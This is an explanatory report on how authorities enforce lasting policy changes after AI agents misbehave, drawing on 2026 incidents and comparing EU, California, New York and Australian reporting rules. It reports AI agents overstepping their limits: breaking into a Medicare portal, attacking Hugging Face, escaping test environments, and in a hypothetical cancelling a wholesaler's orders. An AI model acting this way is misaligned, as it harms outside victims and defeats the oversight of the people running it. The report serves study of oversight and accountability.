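# Enforcing policy changes after AI misbehaviour when several authorities are involved

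## What does it take to enforce a change after an AI system misbehaves?

Enforcing a change after an AI system misbehaves means making the response take effect and last. AI systems sometimes do things nobody asked them to do, such as spending money, opening an account or entering another company's network. Someone then has to find out, establish whose system it was, choose a response, put it into effect and check that it stays in effect. Several parties may have some power to do this. The developer, the company that trained the model, can alter or withdraw it. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the model to use, can switch it off. Regulators, courts, legislatures, insurers, customers and suppliers can impose other consequences. In this report, an authority is any party with such power.

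Enforcement has become more pressing with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or accounts. A chatbot's bad answer does most of its damage through the person who acts on it, but an agent can do damage directly, on the computer of someone who has never dealt with its developer.

### Misbehaviour and policy change

Misbehaviour means conduct by an AI system outside what its developer or user authorised, whether or not it causes harm. The nearest official definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from the US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for highly capable AI.) The guidelines cover "control incidents", in which agents take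 significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. They also cover near-misses, but they exclude cases where an attacker gave the agent hidden instructions, since the agent was then following somebody's orders. The broader definition used here includes those cases, because neither the developer nor the user authorised what the agent did.

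Legislators have mostly defined AI incidents by the harm they cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main statutes. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 also relies largely on harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's definition. Engineers may therefore treat an agent's escape from its test environment as a control incident even if it damages nothing, but the escape may not be reportable under the EU Act, and an authority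 that can act only after harm cannot respond to the warning.

A policy change is a lasting change in the rules under which an AI system is trained, tested, released or supervised. Fines, compensation and technical fixes may lead to a policy change, but each can be completed before one has begun. A fine penalises past conduct, and a developer can pay it and carry on as before. Compensation moves money to the injured party and may change nothing else. A technical fix closes the gap that one agent used but leaves in place the testing rules that let the gap go unnoticed.

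California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that punishing a company is separate from making it change. The state's attorney general sued in November 2026 over the conduct of the company's agents, including a July attack on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Inc. Russia reported that the state wants injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) that would make OpenAI change how it tests models. Any financial sanction is a separate matter for the court. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has yet tested the allegations, and OpenAI disputes that it neglected safety. The state could win a large penalty but no injunction, which would punish OpenAI without requiring it to change its testing.

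### The enforcement chain

Seven steps lie between misbehaviour and a change that holds.

1. Detection. Somebody notices that the system did something unauthorised. Developers and deployers usually control this step because they hold the logs. Their automated monitors miss a good deal, though: Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

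2. Reporting. Whoever noticed tells an authority that can act. Here too the developer usually has the say, except where a statute sets a deadline. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would disclose further incidents, none as severe as those already public, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*. Until the disclosures came, outsiders had only the company's word for the ranking.

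3. Attribution. Somebody establishes which system acted and whose choices led to it. That takes technical records, such as the agent's actions and permissions, and organisational ones, such as who approved what. Control lies with whoever kept the records.

4. Decision. An authority picks a response. A developer's management can do this on its own judgement; a regulator or court needs a legal ground.

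5. Imposition. The response takes effect on the running system. This step belongs to whoever controls access to the model, which is why even a government's order usually has to pass through the developer's engineers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, limit their own scheme for restricting dangerous models to those whose developer (or another upstream party) still controls access. For openly released models they regard such restrictions as largely unenforceable.

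6. Verification. Somebody checks that the change is in place and works. Under the US guidelines the operator itself confirms, before restarting its agents, that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms function, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. The agencies also recommend outside auditors, whom the operator would choose to bring in.

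7. Lifting. Somebody decides that the restriction can end. The guidelines give this to the operator's senior leadership, who should resume only when satisfied with the level of risk. If nobody has settled the conditions for lifting in advance, a pause can lapse when attention moves elsewhere, or drag on after its reason has gone.

The developer appears in nearly every item on the list. A regulator may have authority over the decision but depend on the company it regulates for almost everything before and after it.

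### What accountability requires

Political scientists worked on a version of this problem long before AI agents. Most writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of how to hold European institutions to account. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

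Bovens's definition of accountability requires that consequences be possible, even if the forum never uses them, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. A developer that publishes a frank report on its own agents has been transparent, but it has been accountable only if a particular forum can question the report and consequences can follow from the answer. Bovens also allows a body other than the forum to impose the consequences. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement but usually cannot correct it, so parliament presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. Responses to AI misbehaviour often need a similar chain, in which an evaluator finds the fault, a regulator judges it and the developer's management makes the change.

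In practice, this relationship requires the enforcement chain. The forum cannot hear an explanation of conduct that nobody has detected or reported. It cannot judge sensibly without attribution, and its judgement remains an opinion until someone decides on a consequence and imposes it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a similar list from the political scientist Johan Olsen: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards, and having the capability to sanction. For software built on language models, *LAAF* (2026) treats accountability as present only when an actor, a forum, standards, a process of explanation and real implications are all in place.

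Verification and lifting go slightly beyond Bovens's concept of accountability, which concerns past conduct, because a policy change has to last. The developer must therefore account first for what its system did and later for whether it kept to the change.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the test to AI itself and finds that much of today's AI fails it, since people cannot question it, let alone sanction it. Kun wants to make AI more accountable, but Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, doubt that engineering can solve the problem of sanctions, because nobody can sue or imprison an AI system and it has no capacity for remorse. The second view is the safer basis for enforcement. A model can be retrained or shut down, but people and companies decide whether to do so and must answer for it.

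### The range of possible changes

The table runs roughly from mild to severe.

| Change | Who can decide it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Added monitoring | Developer or deployer; a customer can demand it in a contract | The company that pays for staff and computing; users, who lose some privacy |
| Narrower access | Developer for all its customers; deployer for its own agents | Customers who relied on the lost function; the developer, in revenue |
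| Withdrawal of a model | Developer; a regulator or court with the legal power | Businesses that built on the model; the developer, in revenue and reputation |
| Pause in training | Developer's management; a government with the legal power | The developer and its investors; people waiting for the next model |
| Regulator's order | Regulator, usually subject to appeal in court | The company under the order; the public, which pays for supervision |
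| New law | Legislature | Every company in scope, including those whose systems never misbehaved |

The ordering is not strict. A regulator's order might require only better logs, which would cost far less than a voluntary withdrawal. The order adds legal force, so management can no longer reverse the change on its own. A pause in training is also not always harsher than a withdrawal. Existing customers keep their service during a pause but lose it in a withdrawal, so a small business that depends on the model would clearly prefer the pause.

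Deployers can do more without the developer's permission than the table might suggest. CISA and partner agencies advise organisations that adopt agents to limit the agents' autonomy, keep them away from sensitive data and critical systems, and monitor them continuously.

O'Brien and colleagues list several ways to narrow access to a model: blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone can use it, removing capabilities, banning certain uses and, at the extreme, shutting it down entirely. In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer finds that a higher usage limit has let people run harmful agents. It restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services, and lifts the restriction several months later, once tighter tracking is in place. This case is simple because one company controls every step. O'Brien and colleagues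 concede that real developers have financial, legal and reputational reasons to hold back, and that a company that withdraws a model on its own may lose ground to a less careful rival.

### One incident, four companies

Enforcing a change is harder when control of the system is split. Suppose a developer trains a model and licenses it to a retailer, which runs it as a purchasing agent on servers rented from a cloud company. The agent can't find enough stock to buy, so it gets into the ordering system of a wholesaler in another country and cancels other customers' orders to free up goods. The wholesaler loses two days' trade.

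Each company has only part of the evidence, and the one with the strongest motive to investigate has the least useful part. The wholesaler sees the cancellations but doesn't know that an AI agent made them. The retailer's log shows a successful purchase. The cloud company sees traffic but doesn't know its purpose, and the developer may see nothing because the model is running on someone else's machines.

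The wholesaler complains to its own government, which has never dealt with the developer. The US guidelines recommend giving affected outsiders a channel for reports and coordinating with them, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidelines still leave victims dangerously exposed. The wholesaler's position supports his argument, because it cannot use a reporting channel without knowing whose it is.

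If the trail does reach the other three companies, the developer can blame the retailer's loose instructions, the retailer can blame the model, and the cloud company can say that it only rented out servers. Nguyen and colleagues describe how each boundary in such a supply chain adds trade secrets and missing documents. The wholesaler's government may want a restriction but have no power over any company that could apply it. The developer's home regulator may have that power but could conclude that two days of lost trade don't meet the legal definition of an incident.

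Even if the developer agrees to restrict the model, the copy in use is on the cloud company's servers, so the developer needs a contractual right to access it. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write such restrictions into their contracts beforehand. The retailer can also switch to a rival's model and leave the agent's permissions unchanged, in which case the developer would have kept its promise without helping the wholesaler.

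The companies that own the systems are responsible for checking the restriction and for deciding whether to put the agent back to work. The retailer will want the agent back before its busy season. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who have suffered harm deserve a place in the forum. The wholesaler has no place there, and will learn that the restriction has ended only if somebody chooses to mention it.

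### Why long chains fail

A little arithmetic shows how much the number of steps matters. Give each of the seven an 80% chance of success and assume that they are independent, so that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all seven succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21,

or about 21%. Making a single step certain raises this only to 26%. For the whole chain to work 80% of the time, each step would have to work about 97% of the time.

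This is an illustration and not an estimate, since nobody has measured the 0.8 used here. Public administration researchers once used the same kind of multiplication to argue that the success of any US federal programme was a paradox. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examined their model and found that the result depended on its assumptions and computations, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case.

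The assumption that the steps are independent is the weakest, because the same developer is involved in most of them. If half of all developers cooperate, giving each step a 95% chance of success, and half resist, giving each step a 65% chance, the average for every step is still 80%. But the whole chain succeeds about 70% of the time with a cooperative developer and 5% with a resistant one, or 37% overall. Dependence can also lower the overall chance of success. A heavier penalty may make a decision more effective once an authority reaches it, but may also give the developer a reason not to report.

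The simple model also leaves out second attempts. If another authority could retry any failed step, again with an independent 80% chance of success, each step would succeed 96% of the time and the whole chain about 75% of the time. This is the best argument for having several authorities, but it weakens quickly if they all rely on the same developer's logs, because the second attempt will then tend to fail for the same reason as the first.

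## What did the authorities do after the AI agent incidents of 2026?

After the AI agent incidents of spring and summer 2026, the developers acted first, sometimes on the day they found out. Governments took weeks or months. By early December, governments had opened inquiries, filed a lawsuit and promised laws, but none of the public authorities covered here had yet forced a developer to change how it trains or tests its models.

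### The incidents

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public files while researching public medical spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had seen anyone's personal Medicare details. The agent reached four government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticed at the time.

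The attack on Hugging Face followed in mid-July. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Several hundred agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI says it traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. The models were supposed to be working in a simulated network. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, they had real internet access because of a faulty set-up at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner.

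According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google and Meta later also confirmed that agents had escaped their test environments, and OpenAI reported further incidents involving US federal agencies. The next section discusses how many incidents the companies know about but have not described.

### Who responded, and how quickly

The table gives each authority's first practical or formal step, excluding speeches and meetings. For California, the European Commission and Congress, the delay is counted from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. They probably did not know of OpenAI's role before then, so their true delays may be slightly shorter.

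| Authority | Learned of the incident | First step | Days elapsed | Kind of action | Change in force by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 July (Hugging Face); by 12 August (Australia) | Moved to contain the agents, 20 July; emailed Australia, 10 September | 0; at least 29 | Containment; notification | Release of one model cancelled, by its own decision |
| Anthropic | By 30 July | Disclosed the breaches, 30 July | Unclear | Disclosure | None imposed from outside |
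| Australia | 10 September | Reported the breach to its signals agency, 15 September | 5 | Internal referral, then a review | No new duty on developers |
| California | Late July | Governor's executive order, 18 September | Up to 60 | Instructions to experts, then a lawsuit | No new duty on developers; lawsuit pending |
| European Commission | Late July | Requests for information, October | 73 to 103 | Information-gathering | None |
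| FTC | Unclear | Investigation, confirmed 30 September | Began before OpenAI's disclosure | Investigation | None reported |
| Congress | Late July | Senator's inquiry, early September | About 50 | Inquiry | None reported |

OpenAI's two figures differ because the company could contain its own agents without anyone's help or permission, but telling Australia meant admitting to a foreign government that one of its agents had broken in. The notification took at least four weeks.

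California acted twice. Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September aimed to speed up independent oversight of AI companies and the creation of a "kill switch" for rogue models. Fladgate reports that it gave a group of experts two months to recommend stronger safety laws, so its immediate demands were on the experts and not on OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, up to 119 days after the attack became traceable. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, his complaint relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. That reply does not answer Bonta's claim that OpenAI's own testing was unsafe, though it may be a fair complaint about whom he chose to sue.

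In Europe, officials had done less than early press reports claimed. In mid-October, Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, repeated a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was investigating both companies. Seven weeks later, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had sent each company two sets of questions and received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

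Those questions show how much the Commission depended for information on the companies it might penalise. More than four months after the Hugging Face attack, it was still asking them whether there were any victims in the EU. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December, or in January if the decision was delayed. As of 4 December, the Commission had opened none. Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers what happens inside a company's own tests.

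An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the work had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the investigation can't have been a response to that disclosure. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, also according to Axios. House Speaker Mike Johnson joined President Trump in calling AI company leaders to the White House on 29 September, for a meeting that Johnson said would be about "finding balance" between innovation and safety.

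### How Australia found out

Australia's case is the best documented, and the government there was itself the victim. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent's access on 18 June. The company says it found the activity only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament in November, shows that OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August.

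For about 55 of the 84 days, therefore, nobody knew about the breach, and for at least 29, OpenAI knew and Australia did not. A rule requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have brought the notice forward by about 26 days. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by the agencies that ran the websites, could have shortened the first 55. Albanese accepted part of that point in September, when he said that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

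OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that staff told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and intelligence agency, on 15 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

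OpenAI had also missed an easier opportunity to tell the government when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email went out. OpenAI had known about the breach for at least three weeks by then, but the government received no formal notice until the email arrived in the public inbox.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it meant to finish investigating before fully briefing the agencies, though it concedes that it should have shared its early findings. This is plausible, since early findings are often wrong, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose the inbox it did. Services Australia's slowness is a lesser fault, but it also matters, because a legal deadline for developers would achieve little if the notice then sat with an agency that had no procedure for handling it.

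### From the review to the announcement

Albanese told Altman directly that the delay was unacceptable, then made the breach public on 23 September and announced an urgent review. OpenAI published an apology six days later. By then it had known of the incident for at least 48 days, so the publicity probably prompted the apology more than the discovery did.

The prime minister's department ran the review with several other bodies, including the Signals Directorate and Services Australia. An agency whose handling of the email was in question therefore helped review that handling. The findings may still be right, but outsiders can't judge because the government released the recommendations without the findings or the report. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons.

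The recommendations came out on 10 November, 145 days after the access and 61 days after the notice. There were 18, and the government accepted them all. On the same day Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and new legal obligations for companies that build the most advanced models. These companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
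- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

Information Age reports that the regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke the rules, and that the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. All six obligations reflect advice that a parliamentary committee sent Albanese on 12 October, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The incident seems to have sped up a policy already in preparation. In July, two months before he knew of the breach, Albanese had said that his government would try to legislate national AI standards.

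Some of the 18 recommendations apply to the government itself. Agencies are to get clearer rules on when to report and escalate cyber incidents, and there will be a push to shut down or separate systems that don't need to be connected to the internet. These may be the quickest changes, because the government can make them without legislation or any developer's cooperation.

### What Australia enacted and what it only agreed to consider

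The recommendation was for the Attorney-General's Department to consider options for reforming the criminal law, including penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a separate "failure to prevent" offence. That offence would apply to a company that developed a model which engaged in harmful conduct, if the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Press reports made the outcome sound more settled than it was. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* opened by saying that Australia "will create" such penalties.

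The wording on reporting is just as tentative. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, under which the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Accepting this recommendation commits the government only to considering such a requirement, so it could carry out the recommendation in full without changing anything. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) likewise notes that the published review creates no new reporting duty.

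On reporting, though, ministers went further than their reviewers. They said rapid notification will be mandatory, which commits them to legislate rather than just consider it. The table shows what Australia has decided and what it has left open.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The 18 recommendations | Accepted; the government says that work has begun |
| AI safety regulator | Promised; needs legislation planned for 2027 |
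| Six obligations on developers | Promised; no draft bill or start date when announced |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Promised as "rapid"; no period set |
| Protection for companies that report promptly | Officials are to explore it |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Officials are to consider it |
| Penalty for OpenAI over the June access | None expected |

Much depends on which companies the law will cover, what will count as an incident and how large the penalties will be, all of which Piper Alderman lists as open questions. The firm also notes that Albanese's announcement left out legal protection for companies that report their own incidents, although both the committee and the review had raised it. If the final law contains heavy penalties and no such protection, a company in OpenAI's position in August would have less reason to send the email than it had before the law.

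The government plans to regulate these companies, but it is also encouraging them to train models in Australia, on the theory that this would give officials greater "access and influence". OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney, which could give Australia leverage over the company that it lacked in June. It would also give ministers a reason not to drive the company away. The drafting, particularly the size of the penalties, will probably show which effect is stronger.

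### Why OpenAI faces no penalty

The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not received a formal report of a crime, had not started an investigation and saw no need for further action. The victim was the government, so one of its agencies could have made that report.

Whether OpenAI broke Australian law is an open question. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law". When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. He was also evasive about whether his proposed laws would have covered the June incident.

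The police did not examine the facts, as they usually do before a decision not to prosecute. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. There were reasonable grounds for leniency, since Albanese called the direct consequences minor, the agent took no personal details, and OpenAI did eventually come forward. A prosecution would also have had to address intent, because nobody at OpenAI asked the agent to break in. But an investigation would at least have shown whether the existing law had a gap, which would have helped the people now drafting a new one.

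The lack of a police investigation is a better test of Australia's response than the lack of a new statute, because an investigation would have used powers that already existed. It would be unfair to fault the country for not passing a statute within three months, since criminal law written that fast would probably be bad law.

### Fast but reversible, slow but lasting

Of the seven authorities, only the developers restricted an AI system. OpenAI contained its agents on the day it identified them. On 28 September it cancelled the release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber tests. Governments made referrals, requests and proposals, carried out reviews, and filed lawsuits. Most of them were still at the attribution and decision stages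 of the enforcement chain after the companies had reached imposition.

The companies' measures were also the easiest to undo. A pause in part of OpenAI's training, announced on 18 August, lasted two weeks, and the company chose when it started and ended. OpenAI's management could also revive the cancelled model at any time without anyone else's approval. A statute or an injunction would be much harder to reverse, because that would require a decision by a legislature or a court.

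The lasting measures, however, do not exist yet. Even if Australia introduces its bill on 1 January 2027, that will be 113 days after OpenAI's email, and parliament will still have to debate the bill. In late November, Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* still described the regulator and the criminal-law changes as plans. California's case has only begun, and the Commission's has not formally started. Defenders of the slower route have to rely on what courts and legislatures usually achieve, because these incidents have not yet led to a lasting measure.

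The comparison also makes the companies look somewhat better than they should. They had the logs, the staff and the ability to shut the agents down from the start, while governments started with only what the companies chose to tell them. Australia had no chance to respond in June, July or August, before it received the notice. Its cyber security agency knew within five days of the notice, and the prime minister spoke to Altman within two weeks. That is slow for a cyber incident but quick for a government, and most of the delay came before the notice.

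The timing of OpenAI's apology suggests that publicity worked faster than any formal power, but an apology is not a policy change. Companies can also become less cooperative. In September, while the incidents were still in the news, Anthropic declined to submit its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the UK government's AI testing institute before release. Fladgate reports that this was the first time a developer had held back a major model in this way. The testing was voluntary, so the institute could not require it.

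## Who finds out about misbehaviour, and what makes them report it?

The developer is usually the first who can find out that its AI system has misbehaved, and sometimes the only one. The best-known incidents of 2026 took place during training or testing, when the developer ran the agents and kept the logs. Others learn of such an incident only if the developer tells them or they come across its traces. A developer is more likely to tell them if the law requires disclosure or if the developer expects them to find out anyway.

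### Who holds the evidence

A company may not know about misbehaviour recorded in its own logs. Sidhu and colleagues describe three ways developers monitor models in public use: filters check inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers recheck the exchanges the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs catch some of what both missed. People must still check the alerts, which become more numerous as use grows. OpenAI learned that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal only when it reviewed old records about eight weeks later.

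Outsiders seem to bring most publicly recorded AI incidents to light. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Internal monitoring had caught only 24 of them (5%), and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases had revealed the other 456. As the study acknowledges, an incident that a developer finds and quietly fixes is unlikely ever to enter a public database, so the 5% figure doesn't measure how often developers find out first.

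Mumtaz and colleagues also found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of the incidents that they considered serious enough for the EU AI Act's reporting rule. But they searched incident descriptions for keywords, so a confidential report to a regulator would probably have left no trace, and their sample begins in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act. They also found that companies that caught their own incidents complied with the Act's monitoring rule far more often than companies that did not (87.5% against 5.3%). That gap partly results from their method, because they judged compliance partly by how an incident came to light.

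### How outsiders find out

Victims see the effects of an incident but often not the cause. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and announced it four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The Australian agencies noticed nothing, but one agent reading files on a statistics portal is much harder to spot than several hundred agents attacking a technology company for more than two days.

Independent researchers can sometimes discover misbehaviour from public traces. On 4 September a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They could do this because a wiki keeps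 a public record of every change, and they would have had nothing to reconstruct if the agents had been active inside a private network. The day after the report, OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It published its disclosure framework on 16 September and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

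Outside evaluators can find misbehaviour, but only when the developer gives them access. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. They also describe independent groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, testing models before release under voluntary arrangements. Evaluators complain that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to test. A short test before release also can't reveal what a model did during months of training.

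Employees often know more than any of these outsiders, but they risk their jobs if they speak. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) bars developers of the largest models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report concerns. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who wins a lawsuit over a violation can recover legal fees.

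The protection covers only disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or foreign governments, so an OpenAI employee who wrote directly to Australia in 2026 could not have relied on it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed contractors from the protection while amending the bill, although developers use outside firms for some testing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on other laws.

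### California's figures: 80 incidents, 27 disclosed

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state made this claim in a lawsuit filed on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

No court has tested the allegation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may be trivial. According to the Bulgarian news report *Калифорния съди OpenAI*, Attorney General Rob Bonta says that OpenAI did not supply the details his office had requested in order to assess them. If so, the state may not know how serious most of them were. OpenAI replied that it had made serious and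 transparent efforts to understand and address what its models did.

The count covers only OpenAI, so it can't show that OpenAI discloses less than its rivals. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, but the lawsuit contains no similar figure for that company.

Even so, the difference between the two figures suggests that legal powers can bring more incidents to light. OpenAI chose which 27 incidents to publish. It gave the larger figure to an office that could compel answers and that served it with a subpoena on 30 September. It is unclear whether OpenAI disclosed the figure because of the subpoena, but investigators apparently learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

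The state also alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the state's two legal claims do not include a failure to file a required report. One likely reason is that California's reporting law covers very few incidents of this kind.

### What developers must report

Three sets of rules apply or will soon apply to the largest developers. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act imposes the duty to report, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that sign it should comply. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

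| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California |
| Trigger | A "serious incident", defined by the harm it causes | A "critical safety incident" | As in California |
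| Deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; staged deadlines in the Code | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | European AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, as in California |
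| Penalty for silence | Administrative fines | Civil penalty of up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation; large developers only |

What counts as a reportable incident matters more than the deadlines, although the deadlines are the most visible difference between the two states. Both states define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events. Two are incidents that cause death or injury, either because someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or because of a loss of control. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in circumstances that materially increase catastrophic risk.

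On the public facts, the Medicare incident fits none of these. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack comes closer, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived their developer and whether the attack raised catastrophic risk. The 72-hour deadline doesn't start unless an incident qualifies.

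If the trigger had covered the Medicare incident, which OpenAI had logged by 12 August, New York's deadline would have passed on 15 August and California's on 27 August. OpenAI did not email Australia until 10 September. New York's wording also leaves less room for OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating first. The deadline there runs from when a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and the developer can amend its report later. California's runs from "discovering" the incident, so a developer could more easily argue that it was still investigating.

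Neither state requires the developer to tell the victim. The report would have gone to officials in Sacramento or New York, and the Australian government would have learned of the incident only if an official had passed the report on. Both states exempt these reports from public records requests, which may make developers more candid but keeps the information from everyone else. From 2028 the New York office must send the governor and legislative leaders an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed.

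The EU's trigger covers more kinds of harm, but it still requires harm to have happened. The Code defines near misses, but Schwab and colleagues explain that one reaches the AI Office only if the developer decides that the near miss materially undermines the developer's earlier case for the model's safety. This leaves the decision to the company with the most to lose from a report.

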